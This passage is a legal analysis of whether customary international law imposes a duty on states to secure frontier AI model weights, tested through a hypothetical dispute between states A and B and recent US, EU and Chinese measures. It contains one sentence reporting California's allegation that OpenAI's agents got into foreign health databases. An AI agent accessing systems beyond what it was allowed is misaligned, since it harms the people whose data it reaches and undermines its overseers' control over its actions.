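If 28 countries are too few to create a rule that binds all states, they might still create one among themselves through particular custom, which Conclusion 16 recognises. In the *Right of Passage* case between Portugal and India (1960), the International Court of Justice saw no reason why a long practice between only two states could not create rights and duties for both.

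Particular custom needs fewer states but stricter proof. A general rule requires only broad and representative acceptance with little or no objection, and it also binds states that have said nothing. For a particular rule, every state in the group must follow the practice and accept it as law within the group. In the *Asylum* case, Colombia had to prove that the regional custom it alleged had become binding on Peru, even if other Latin American states had accepted it.

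This makes particular custom almost useless to B. A particular custom creates neither duties nor rights for states outside the group. A has no weight-security law and denies the duty, so it is outside the group and not bound. B could invoke the custom only if it belonged to the group.

It is also doubtful that the countries with weight-security laws form such a group. EU members already have to apply the AI Act under the EU treaties, and the International Law Commission does not treat compliance with a treaty as evidence of opinio juris. A rule between the EU and the United States would need the US government's acceptance, which three state legislatures cannot easily give on its behalf.

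A group of states linked by technology instead of geography faces a further difficulty, because particular custom has mostly been regional. The Commission sees no reason in principle why such custom could not develop among states with "a common cause, interest or activity", and Belarus told it that customs already exist among "space-faring nations" and in other high-tech fields. The Czech Republic replied that nobody had produced a practical example of a particular custom without a geographical link, and the United States called the idea purely theoretical. The Nordic countries would not rule it out, but wanted the common feature to be very clearly identifiable.

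The few states with frontier developers have an obvious activity in common, so they could one day accept a customary duty of due diligence among themselves, which supports Belarus's view. The Czech Republic's view better fits the present evidence, which does not prove that they have done so. If the United States and China both accepted the duty, it would cover most frontier models even without binding any other state. But each would have to accept it as law, and an unspoken similarity between their statutes would not be enough.

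### Objecting in time

If a significant number of states object to an emerging rule, no rule forms, because there is no general practice that states accept as law. If only one or a few object, the rule may still form and bind everyone else. Each objecting state is then a persistent objector, and Conclusion 15 exempts it from the rule for as long as it maintains its objection.

The International Law Commission illustrates both aims with the territorial sea, the belt of water a coastal state controls. As a rule allowing belts of up to 12 nautical miles emerged, some states preferred limits of three, four or six. They may have hoped to make a narrower limit the general rule, but in any case they did not want other states to enforce wider belts against them.

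The conditions are strict. The state must object clearly and in time, make its objection known to other states, and then maintain it, though it need not repeat it on every occasion. In its comments, the Netherlands reiterated its objection to the requirement to maintain the objection, which it thought illogical because a state that has clearly refused a rule in time should not have to go on refusing it.

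A state therefore does not become a persistent objector through domestic politics alone. President Trump's order to challenge state AI laws concerns who regulates AI within the United States, and is not a statement to other governments that the country rejects an international duty to secure model weights. The statements by Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada that diligence in cyberspace is voluntary come closer to persistent objection, because those governments were describing their view of international law. However, they were not discussing model weights, and their position as objectors would be safer if they expressly rejected a duty to secure them.

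When few states are relevant to a rule, it is harder to distinguish an objection that exempts only the objector from one that prevents the rule from forming. One objector among 193 states can be an exception, but if that objector is the United States or China, the remaining practice may not be general. Lawyers disagree about whether a single specially affected state can block a rule. *The Specially-Affecting States Doctrine* quotes a commentator who thinks that one state would not necessarily be enough, but that several together would be.

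A first told B after the blackout that it had not agreed to the duty. An objection made after a rule has formed does not exempt a state from it, so A has to argue that the rule does not exist.

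## What revoked, amended and vetoed rules do to the evidence

A general practice must be consistent as well as widespread, and rules on AI have changed quickly since 2023. The United States abandoned two federal rules on model weights within four months. California's governor vetoed the bill that came closest to the duty B alleges, and New York weakened its own law before it took effect. A can argue, largely correctly, that such a practice is too unsettled to support a customary rule. A may also argue that a state that can repeal a law at will does not believe international law requires it, but A would need more evidence for this than the repeal itself.

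### What governments withdrew or changed

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies developing the largest models. The reports had to cover who owned and held the weights and the "physical and cybersecurity measures" that protected them, but the order set no minimum standard for those measures. The order resembled California's later law, except that companies reported to the government instead of the public.

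President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, along with dozens of others. Three days later he signed another order that described existing AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation". Neither order discussed the security of model weights. The reporting duty ended because it was part of a policy the new president rejected, and it is hard to tell whether anyone in his administration objected to the duty itself. The administration's July 2025 AI plan called for working with developers to protect their technology from hackers and insiders.

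The Commerce Department had meanwhile tried export controls. A rule it published on 15 January 2025 required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, and made some exemptions conditional on storing weights securely. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The department said that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. That last reason concerns other states, but they wanted easier access to American chips, not protection from stolen models.

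In California, SB 1047 would have required developers to take "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorised access to their largest models, including by sophisticated attackers. This is nearly the statute that B says A should have passed. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. But he agreed that developers needed safety protocols and that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which requires developers to publish their security practices.

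New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required large developers to write and follow a protocol describing reasonable cybersecurity protections, and to report a theft of model weights within 72 hours if it clearly increased the risk of serious harm. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amendments, which it passed in early 2026. The amendments replaced the protocol with a framework like California's. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Developers now have to report a theft as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Hochul said the purpose was to create a common benchmark with California.

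The European Union also amended its AI Act in 2026, mainly to postpone the rules on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission had proposed the delay because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and because it wanted to reduce compliance costs. The postponed rules include a cybersecurity requirement in Article 15, so A could truthfully say that the EU has postponed a cybersecurity duty. But the amendments did not change Article 55, which protects frontier models.

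### The drafts in Congress

In June 2026 a bipartisan group of representatives released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years. A document from one sponsor's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as being "federalized", and said that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the standards. The sponsors said they wanted a clear national framework that protects the public without holding back innovation.

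In July, some of the same representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Its sponsors want uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

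Three senators were negotiating a separate bill that month but had not published a text. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would override state AI laws and create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026.

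A federal override would not necessarily hurt B's case. The June draft would require large developers to publish how they handle the cybersecurity of their nonpublic weights, and would make them liable for up to $1 million a day if they violated the bill's safety requirements. If Congress passed it, B would lose three state laws but gain a national one that has much the same clause and is stronger evidence. The Senate's duty of care could help B more, because it sounds closer to due diligence than a duty to publish does. For now, the drafts prove little for either side, because a proposal circulated by a few legislators does not commit the United States to anything.

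### One country's practice as a whole

Conclusion 7 of the ILC Conclusions requires a court to consider all of a state's available practice and assess it as a whole. If that practice varies, the court may give it less weight. Practice can vary between state organs or within one organ over time, and the American record contains both kinds of variation.

The International Law Commission illustrates the method with Greek practice in the *Jurisdictional Immunities* case. Greece's Supreme Court had ruled that a foreign state had no immunity for what its armed forces did on Greek territory during a war, which supported Italy's argument. But a special supreme court disagreed, the Greek government refused to enforce the first ruling, and the Supreme Court later changed its position. The International Court of Justice concluded that Greek practice, taken as a whole, contradicted Italy's argument,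 so Italy could not rely on the first ruling in isolation.

B would make the same mistake if it cited only SB 53. A fair account of American practice also has to include the revoked order, the abandoned export rule, the veto and the president's instruction to challenge state AI laws. It should also include the June 2026 executive order, which set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call.

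Some inconsistency in a state's practice can be excused. In the *Fisheries* case of 1951, Britain challenged how Norway drew the boundaries of its coastal waters and pointed to contradictions in Norway's past conduct. The International Court of Justice attached little importance to "the few uncertainties or contradictions", which it thought understandable given how much facts and conditions had varied over a long period. Norway's practice went back to 1812. B cannot make the same argument about the United States, whose federal practice on weight security began only in 2023 and had reversed direction by 2025.

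The American record can also be read as consistent, but that reading is worse for B. The International Law Commission notes that national judgments overruled on a particular point are generally not considered relevant. If the same applies to revoked orders, Biden's order is no longer evidence. The remaining federal evidence is of a government that, since January 2025, has relied on voluntary cooperation and opposed state laws on AI. On either reading, a court would treat the United States as very weak evidence that countries require companies to secure their model weights. The counts of relevant states that leave it out are therefore more realistic.

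A could call the veto of SB 1047 deliberate inaction, since California considered a duty to secure models and refused to impose it. That is better evidence against B's rule than silence. But Newsom objected to the bill's design and its choice of models. He did not say that developers should be free to leave their weights unprotected, and the law he signed a year later presupposes that they will have security measures to describe publicly.

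### How much inconsistency is too much

Conclusion 8 applies a similar test to all the relevant states together. If their conduct varies so much that there is no pattern, there is no general practice. Their conduct need not be completely uniform, however, and the International Court of Justice has found practice consistent enough in some cases and too inconsistent in others.

In *Asylum*, inconsistency helped to defeat Colombia's claim. The International Court of Justice (1950) complained of a "rapid succession of conventions on asylum, ratified by some States and rejected by others". No more than eleven states had ratified the 1933 convention that Colombia relied on most, and only two had ratified another from 1939. Peru had ratified neither. Official documents from both governments also contradicted their arguments in court, but the judges treated none of the documents as decisive.

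*Fisheries* is less helpful to B than the court's tolerance of Norway suggests. Britain had also argued that custom limited the straight line a state could draw to close off a bay to ten miles. The court found that this was not a general rule, because some states had adopted the ten-mile limit and others a different one. The court was lenient about contradictions in one state's long practice, but strict about disagreement between states over what the alleged rule required. States also disagree about what B's rule requires. The EU requires security, California requires publication, and Japan and the United Kingdom require neither.

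B's best authority is *Nicaragua*, which the court decided in 1986. The court held that the ban on using force against other states was customary even though states often violate it. It required only that their conduct be generally consistent with the rule and that they treat departures from it as breaches. A state that breaks a rule but defends itself by claiming an exception confirms the rule, because it accepts that it needs an excuse.

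The American officials who dropped the federal rules said the rules were bad for innovation. They did not plead an exception to any international duty, so their explanation does not support a duty of diligence under *Nicaragua*. B could cite *Nicaragua* if a government failed to enforce its law on securing model weights and then told its neighbours after a theft that no reasonable inspection could have stopped such skilled thieves. *Nicaragua* also concerned a prohibition that states professed even while breaking it, and B has not shown that states profess a duty to secure weights.

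B might reply that some of the reversals concern different rules. The International Law Commission says that a test of consistency should compare only instances that raised the same or similar issues. A requirement to get an export licence is not very similar to a duty to prevent theft. B can fairly ask a court to ignore most of the export rule, but then B cannot count the rule in its favour either. The same objection applies to laws that only require publication, so a strict comparison removes most of the practice along with some of the contradictions.

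The American measures are most consistent on disclosure. Biden's order, SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the House draft all require, or would require, developers to disclose how they protect their model weights. Two American texts went further, but SB 1047 was vetoed and the first version of the RAISE Act was amended. If a custom grew from this practice, it would more likely oblige states to make companies explain their security than to ensure that the security is good. Even the practice of disclosure has had a gap at the federal level since Biden's order was revoked in January 2025.

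### How long the rules have lasted

| Rule | Start | End | Time in force by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal reporting order | 30 October 2023 | 20 January 2025 | Nearly 15 months |
| US export control on weights | Compliance due 15 May 2025 | Abandoned 13 May 2025 | Companies never had to comply |
| Article 55 of the EU's AI Act | 2 August 2025 | Still in force | 16 months |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Still in force | 11 months |

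The short periods make reversals more damaging to B, though they do not defeat it by themselves. In the *North Sea* cases, the International Court of Justice allowed custom to form quickly only if practice during that time was both extensive and virtually uniform. Norway could set its few contradictions against more than a century of steady conduct, but a 16-month-old rule has no comparable record.

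Timing could still help B later. The International Law Commission notes in a footnote that it may matter whether consistent practice followed earlier inconsistent practice. If Congress passed a national law on weight security and kept it through a change of president, the 2025 revocation might come to look like an early inconsistency. The present evidence does not show that pattern, because the American reversals are recent and the federal government has not yet settled on a replacement.

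### Does freedom to repeal show that a state is not bound?

A's more ambitious argument is that if governments add and remove these laws as they please, they must believe the laws are optional. According to A, the International Law Commission confirms that a practice does not create custom when states consider themselves legally free to follow or disregard it.

*Right of Passage* gives A some support. Portugal held two enclaves inside India, and its officials had to cross Indian territory to reach them from the Portuguese port of Daman. India blocked the route in 1954, and Portugal claimed that a long local practice had given it a right to cross. The International Court of Justice (1960) found a right of passage for private persons, civil officials and goods, but none for soldiers, armed police or weapons. A dissenting opinion called this distinction "artificial and unfounded" (International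 Court of Justice, 1960).

Civilians and goods had crossed freely for more than 125 years, and this did not change when British rule in India ended. Armed forces, however, had needed permission each time. Portugal argued that the authorities had always given it, but the court thought this made no difference, because the need for permission implied that they could refuse. A state that regularly grants permission does not become obliged to grant it if both sides accept that it may refuse.

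A legislature's power to repeal a weight-security law does not make the law a favour to other states, though A would like to argue that it does. India's power to refuse was a power against Portugal, and Portugal acknowledged it every time it asked for permission. B has never acknowledged such a power by asking A's parliament for permission to be safe from stolen models. A parliament's power to repeal a statute comes from its own constitution and settles what it may do under domestic law, whereas custom depends on what the state believes it may do to other states.

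Judge Sture Petrén made an argument closer to A's in 1974, when Australia tried to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the Pacific. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States had banned such tests among themselves in a 1963 treaty that allowed each party to withdraw. Petrén (1974), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Petrén*, inferred from the withdrawal clause that these states did not think custom prohibited the tests, since a state would gain nothing by leaving the treaty if custom already banned them.

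This inference is plausible, but a treaty can allow withdrawal even when its rules are also customary law. The Genocide Convention lets its parties withdraw even though its first article confirms that genocide is a crime under international law. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 also allow withdrawal, and state that a country that leaves them keeps its obligations under the law of nations. States may include an exit clause routinely, or because a treaty adds procedures and details that custom does not require. Petrén had better evidence. Several states had conducted atmospheric tests, China very recently, and the many countries that received the fallout had generally not protested that the tests broke customary law. The court did not rule on whether they did, because it held that France's promise to stop testing had left nothing to decide.

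B replies to A that a legislature can repeal any ordinary statute, including one that carries out an international duty. In 1964, for example, the British Parliament repealed an act from Queen Anne's reign that protected ambassadors from arrest for debt. Nobody concluded that Britain now felt free to make such arrests, because the repealing act put the rules of a new diplomatic treaty in its place. The power to repeal a law therefore doesn't show whether a state thinks it must have that law or merely finds it useful, though the circumstances of an actual repeal sometimes do.

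Imagine that countries C, D and E each have a law requiring developers to take reasonable measures to secure their model weights. All three repeal their laws in the same year.

C moves the requirement, word for word, into a general statute on critical infrastructure. C's developers have to do exactly what they did before, so C's practice continues, though someone who only counted repeals would record a reversal. A court can learn nothing from the change about whether C thinks it owes the requirement to other states, since C may only have wanted to tidy its statutes.

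D repeals its law because developers complained about the cost. Its government does not replace the law or mention other countries. D's practice has ended, but the evidence about its beliefs is only moderately bad for B. The International Law Commission considers practice more likely to reflect acceptance as law when it imposes significant costs on the state or goes against its clear interests. Giving up a measure as soon as it becomes expensive suggests that the state did not accept it as law. But D might believe that inspections by its security service are enough, since due diligence usually leaves a state some choice of means. It might also know it has a duty and be breaking it to save money.

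In E, the minister tells parliament that the government can repeal the law because international law does not require any state to make companies secure their weights. This is direct evidence against opinio juris. The International Law Commission accepts that a statement denying that any rule exists may cancel the effect of a practice if it is made at the time of the practice. E's minister spoke at the repeal, so the statement does not prove what the earlier parliament believed when it passed the law. It does show E's present position, which may count as an objection to any rule that is forming if E tells other states about it and maintains it.

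The American revocations are most like D's repeal. Officials cited cost and innovation, and did not say whether the United States owed other countries anything. New York's amendments partly resemble C's repeal, but the replacement was weaker than the original. A federal override like the House draft would also resemble C's repeal if the national clause on weights were as strong as the state clauses it replaced. None of the reasons given for these changes is like E's, so A cannot present any of them as an official denial that the duty exists.

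Other governments could have objected when the federal rules ended, but none appears to have protested that the United States was withdrawing a protection it owed them. Petrén looked for this kind of protest in 1974 and did not find it. The silence is weak evidence against B's claim that states regard such protection as something they owe one another, because few foreign ministries are likely to have been following one clause of a reporting order.

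## Whether legislators acted from a sense of duty to other states

Premise 3, that states accept the practice as law, is the weakest part of B's argument. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union gave many reasons for regulating frontier AI, including public safety, public trust, innovation and a single European market. They did not write in their findings, recitals or signing statements that customary international law required these rules or that they owed the rules to other countries.

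Legislators rarely explain their views on customary law, so B could still look for indirect evidence. But that evidence must suggest that they passed the laws out of a sense of legal obligation.

### What a court would look for

Under Conclusion 9 of the ILC Conclusions, a practice supports a customary rule only if states follow it "with a sense of legal right or obligation". A sense of right is enough for a rule that permits something, such as orbiting a satellite over another country. B alleges a duty, so it needs evidence that states acted from a sense of obligation.

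The leading authority is *North Sea Continental Shelf*. Denmark and the Netherlands relied on a treaty rule called equidistance, which puts every point on a seabed boundary equally far from both coasts. They cited about fifteen examples of its use. The International Court of Justice noted that more than half of the states concerned had joined the 1958 treaty, or soon would, so they were presumably applying it. The others had chosen equidistance without joining the treaty, but that did not prove they thought custom required it. The court held that, to establish custom, a practice had to be "evidence of a belief that this practice is rendered obligatory" by a rule of law.

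B's evidence has the same weakness. EU members apply the AI Act because EU law binds them. California did not have to pass SB 53 and could have done so for its own reasons.

In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice reasoned similarly about states that had not acted. A French steamer had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish people, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. France argued that custom left such prosecutions to the country whose flag the officer's ship flew, since other countries had hardly ever brought one. The court replied that, even if this was true, it showed only that states had often chosen not to prosecute. Their restraint could create a custom only if they were "conscious of having a duty to abstain". Turkey won on the president's casting vote after the judges split six to six. States later reversed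 the result by treaty, but the International Court of Justice relied on the reasoning about duty in 1969.

Conclusion 10 lists possible evidence of a sense of obligation, including official publications, government legal opinions, diplomatic correspondence and national court decisions. The International Law Commission considers a public statement on a state's behalf the clearest evidence, and notes that a government can make one when it introduces a bill. The Commission describes national legislation as "most often the product of political choices", but legislation can be valuable evidence, particularly if a statement during its passage specified that custom requires it or that it gives effect to custom.

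When the US Congress passed the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act in 1976, it declared in a single sentence that international law gives states no immunity from foreign courts over their commercial activities. That sentence concerns what courts may do rather than what a state must do, but it suggests that American legislators can record their view of international law in a statute when they have one.

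### The reasons for the American laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, opens with 16 findings. In several, the legislators praised California's AI industry and the technology's benefits, from medicine to predicting wildfires. In others, they explained that published information builds public trust, that incident reports help officials respond, and that the law should not burden smaller companies. The specific threats they named were hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over AI. They did not mention victims abroad or any obligation under international law.

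Two of the findings help B less than their wording suggests. In one, the legislators worried about AI systems built without "careful diligence and reasonable precaution". In the other, they called for due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". International courts have described a state's due diligence in nearly the same terms, but the legislators were writing about developers. Due care is also the ordinary standard in American negligence law, which is a more likely source of the phrase. SB 53 also requires developers to explain how they use "international standards", but these are technical standards, not obligations under international law.

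Governor Newsom was also thinking mainly of people in the United States. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he wrote that the law would let California act quickly "to protect public safety, cybersecurity, and national security". He wanted Californians, "and by extension, the nation", to have more confidence in frontier models. He mentioned "a blueprint for well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders", but tied this to the lack of federal standards. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as a blueprint for other U.S. states. Even if Newsom also had other countries in mind, offering them a policy to copy would not acknowledge a duty to them.

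The Office of the Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), emphasizes commerce in its title. In a section on "California's AI dominance", the office counts 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in the state.

Legislative staff described the dangers more broadly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) warns that attackers, some of them with state backing, could use AI against critical infrastructure such as power grids, as happened to B. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) includes a statement from the author's office, which quotes an expert report on risks with "far-reaching consequences for the state and beyond". In explaining why whistleblowers need protection, the Senate's staff added that dangerous development practices could affect "millions,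 if not billions, of people". The United States has about 340 million inhabitants, so billions of people must include foreigners. These passages come nearest to a concern for harm abroad, but they describe who might get hurt without mentioning any duty California owes them.

Sen. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored another Californian law, SB 813, to set up independent assessments of AI risks, went a little further. According to his office, he said that the most powerful AI systems, combined with AI agents, "pose real threats to humanity". A threat to humanity includes a threat to other countries, but McNerney's stated reason for California to act was that the federal government was unable or unwilling to.

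None of the ten findings in the bill that amended New York's RAISE Act, including the one on due care, mentions other countries' rights (New York State Senate, 2026). Legislators took most of these findings from California. The original bill aimed to limit critical harm by requiring safety reports, according to its text as quoted in the New York Law Journal (2025). When the law was signed, its sponsors said it protects New Yorkers while "supporting innovation and economic growth" (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025).

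Governor Hochul addressed the same audience when she wrote on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI" but that she did care (City & State New York, 2025). In a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, she complained that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", a worry about whether companies could tell what the law required of them.

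### The reasons for the European law

The European Union's reasons are harder to interpret, because its institutions need a legal basis in the EU treaties for every law. In the AI Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, they relied on Article 16, which concerns personal data, and Article 114, which lets the Union harmonise national laws to improve its single market.

The AI Act's statement of purpose, in the European Commission's *Article 1*, begins with improving the internal market. It then lists protecting health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy and the environment, but only against the harmful effects of AI systems "in the Union". The Act also defines systemic risk partly by its impact on the Union market. In a 2026 regulation, the European Parliament and Council relied on Article 114 alone and again described the Act's aim as improving the internal market.

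The EU AI Act's legal basis in Article 114, which concerns the internal market, does not rule out a sense of duty to other states, but it isn't evidence of one. Drafters have good reason to write about the market, whatever else they want to achieve, because in 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a ban on tobacco advertising that did not do enough for the internal market to fit Article 114's predecessor. However, the drafters did refer to public international law when they explained why the Act does not cover military uses, and they could have done the same for stolen models.

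The passage on model weights does seem to have an international source. In October 2023 the G7 governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct that suggests AI developers secure model weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. The European Commission's *Recital 115* contains the same list in nearly the same words. If the drafters took the list from the code, their source was a document that the G7 governments had chosen not to make binding.

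### The reasons for export controls

Governments mostly justify export controls by citing their own security. The US Commerce Department cited American national security and foreign policy as grounds for its abandoned 2025 rule on model weights. It warned that adversaries could use advanced models to develop weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks, though it also wanted trusted partners to share the benefits of AI. AsiaOne reported in October 2026 that China's commerce ministry gave preventing misuse as one aim of its draft controls. Some of that misuse would presumably happen abroad, but AsiaOne did not report any mention of a duty to other states.

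The United States and China both have general export laws that would have made it easy to mention an international obligation. The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 includes fulfilling the country's "declared international obligations" among the reasons for restricting exports. China's Export Control Law of 2020 has a similar purpose and gives non-proliferation as its example. Most such obligations come from treaties and UN decisions about weapons, and neither government is known to have declared one about model weights.

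The table sorts the reasons given for each measure. A dash means that the official statements described above do not include that purpose.

| Measure | Domestic safety | National security | Commerce | Harm abroad | Legal duty to other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Protect the public and consumers | One of Newsom's reasons | Keep the state's AI industry strong | Risks "for the state and beyond" | — |
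| New York's RAISE Act | Protect New Yorkers | — | Innovation, growth and a common benchmark with California | — | — |
| EU AI Act | Protect health, safety and rights in the Union | — | Improve the internal market | — | — |
| US export rule on weights | — | Main reason | Share benefits with trusted partners | — | — |
| China's draft export controls | — | Prevent misuse | Keep most AI technology freely exportable | Possibly, as part of preventing misuse | — |

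### Mixed motives

B's lawyers can point out that governments usually have several reasons for a law. The International Law Commission excludes a practice only if it is "motivated solely" by non-legal considerations. If Newsom had also cited a legal duty to protect other countries, that statement would still have counted despite his pride in California's AI industry. Congress gave both kinds of reason in 1976, when it stated its view of international law and also wrote that its new act would serve the interests of justice.

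Mixed motives help B only if at least one of them is a sense of legal obligation. The motives for SB 53 are safety, security and commerce, not legal obligation. Concern for people abroad would not be enough either. A government may send earthquake relief to a neighbour out of sympathy, without thinking that international law requires it.

Legislative findings may not mention a duty to other states even if legislators believed they had one, because legislators write findings for voters, companies and domestic courts, who have little interest in customary international law. The International Law Commission's commentary also allows other evidence of that belief, such as a government's legal opinion that becomes public years later. A court could accept that such an opinion might exist, but it could not base a rule on one that nobody has produced.

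### Whether the laws are costly

The burden a practice places on a government also matters, because a government that accepts that burden to protect foreigners, when it would rather not, may well think it has to.

Laws that require AI developers to protect model weights from theft mostly benefit the states that pass them. A theft would give foreign competitors a valuable product, and the thieves might use the model to attack the developer's own country first.

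The Californian law also costs little. The Senate Rules Committee reported an estimate that the state's Department of Justice would spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff. Supporters of the bill argued that its demands on large companies were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

Legislators had further reduced the law's costs for companies in order to answer their critics. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they removed independent audits that were due to start in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Nothing in the committee's account of these changes suggests that anyone thought a duty to other countries limited the bargaining, although legislators could bargain like this over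 how to fulfil such a duty.

The European duty is more demanding, but much of its cost falls on American companies. B's list has no law like one in which a state with a single, struggling developer makes that company spend a tenth of its revenue on security, mainly to protect foreign power grids. Such a law would give B much better evidence.

### Kirgis's sliding scale

B might ask instead whether it needs much proof of opinio juris. In *Custom on a Sliding Scale* (1987), the American law professor Frederic Kirgis argued that strong state practice can make up for weak opinio juris, and vice versa. Very frequent and consistent practice creates a rule with little or no separate proof of opinio juris, unless there is evidence that states acted for non-legal reasons. As practice becomes rarer or less consistent, the proof of opinio juris must be stronger, until a clearly demonstrated opinio juris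 needs hardly any supporting practice. This would explain the *Nicaragua* judgment on the use of force.

Kirgis also thought that courts accept weaker evidence if the conduct in question is very destabilising or morally distasteful and the proposed rule is reasonable. This could help B, because a criminal gang with a frontier model is destabilising and a duty to take reasonable precautions is not excessive.

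But B would lose even on Kirgis's scale. It has only a few recent and inconsistent laws, so it would need very clear opinio juris, and it has almost none. Even if many more states passed similar laws, A could still rely on the exception for non-legal reasons, because legislators have given so many such reasons for their laws.

The International Law Commission rejected theories that emphasise either state practice or opinio juris over the other, though its members were a little more flexible in debate. Wood reported in 2014 that the relative weight of the two elements might vary with the circumstances, and governments wanted the Commission to address this. A court may therefore examine one element more closely than the other, but it must find both.

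Wood also cited investment treaties in which the United States, Rwanda and Uruguay said they understood custom as practice that states "follow from a sense of legal obligation". These treaties make it difficult for B to argue that American practice on AI can create custom without that sense of obligation.

### How a new duty can begin

Taken literally, the test in *North Sea* would allow a new custom to begin only if the first legislators to follow it mistakenly believed that it already existed. Suppose that the EU was the first to make developers secure their models, and that its legislators believed custom obliged them to. If no other state had such a rule, they were mistaken, because a custom requires a general practice. If they were right, the custom already existed and their law did not help to create it.

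In his *North Sea* dissent, Judge Lachs called it a fiction to suppose that even the states that start a practice believe themselves bound to follow it. Judge Tanaka, who also dissented, thought that courts should infer acceptance from the practice and from the need that states felt for it, rather than search for each government's motives. The legal philosopher John Finnis later suggested that the first states can judge that a subject ought to have a common, authoritative rule, and that their own practice would be a suitable one if others adopted it. On his account, they don't need to believe falsely that they are already bound.

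Lachs was right about the first states to adopt a practice, and the ILC Conclusions are compatible with his view. A court can ask whether states have come to accept the practice as law by the time of the dispute, whatever the first of them believed. When President Truman claimed the continental shelf, he argued that any coastal nation could control the resources of its shelf, calling this "reasonable and just".

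Newsom's "blueprint" is the nearest Californian equivalent. It partly fits Finnis's account, since Newsom hoped others would adopt similar policies. But he was recommending a policy, chiefly to the federal government and other American states, not proposing a duty that countries would owe one another.

B doesn't have to prove that the EU or California felt bound when they started legislating, but it does have to show that later states followed them from a sense of obligation. New York followed California, but Governor Hochul's stated purpose was to create a common benchmark between the two, which makes compliance easier for companies. That purpose had nothing to do with obligations between countries.

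### What governments have told each other

Diplomatic protests can be better evidence of opinio juris than statutes. If France wrote to the United States that an American developer's poor security broke international law, France would be asserting the duty at the risk of straining relations. The American reply might show whether the United States accepted the duty too.

No government appears to have made such a protest publicly about model weights. Foreign governments may have had at least one occasion for a similar complaint, because California alleges that OpenAI's agents got into their health databases. But the European investigations that Reuters reported would examine whether OpenAI and Anthropic complied with EU law, not whether the United States broke a duty to Europe.

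The 2017 WannaCry attack was closer to B's case. That April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a hacking tool widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. A month later, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. The US government had apparently lost its own tool, so other states had a more direct complaint against the US than B has against A.

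Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the loss of the hacking tools to a theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. Russia's President Putin also blamed American intelligence, but he compared the tools to a genie let out of a lamp and did not allege a breach of international law. The British government blamed North Korean hackers and did not publicly claim that the United States had failed in a duty to Britain. Britain may have wanted to spare an ally, and its own agencies have hacking tools that could also be lost. Even so, the governments with the best reason to assert a duty to guard such tools did not do so publicly.

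The European Union came somewhat closer to B's position in July 2021, when it urged China to stop malicious cyber activity from its territory and to take feasible steps to investigate. But the EU based this request on the UN's voluntary norms, and it was complaining about hacking from China, not theft from a Chinese company.

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". The signatories acknowledged harm across borders more clearly than California's legislators did, but they placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on developers.

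In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution encouraging states to promote safeguards that include physical security and the security of AI systems. Under Conclusion 10 of the International Law Commission's conclusions on identifying customary international law, states' conduct in connection with such a resolution can be evidence of opinio juris. But governments that thought customary law already required these safeguards would probably have recalled the obligation instead of encouraging one another to act.

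The lack of protests is only weak evidence against the duty, since states may complain in private and have had few occasions to complain. B's claim against A might be the first public one of its kind. It would count as B's statement that the duty exists, and A's reply would count as a denial.

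## What the statutes can show without proving custom

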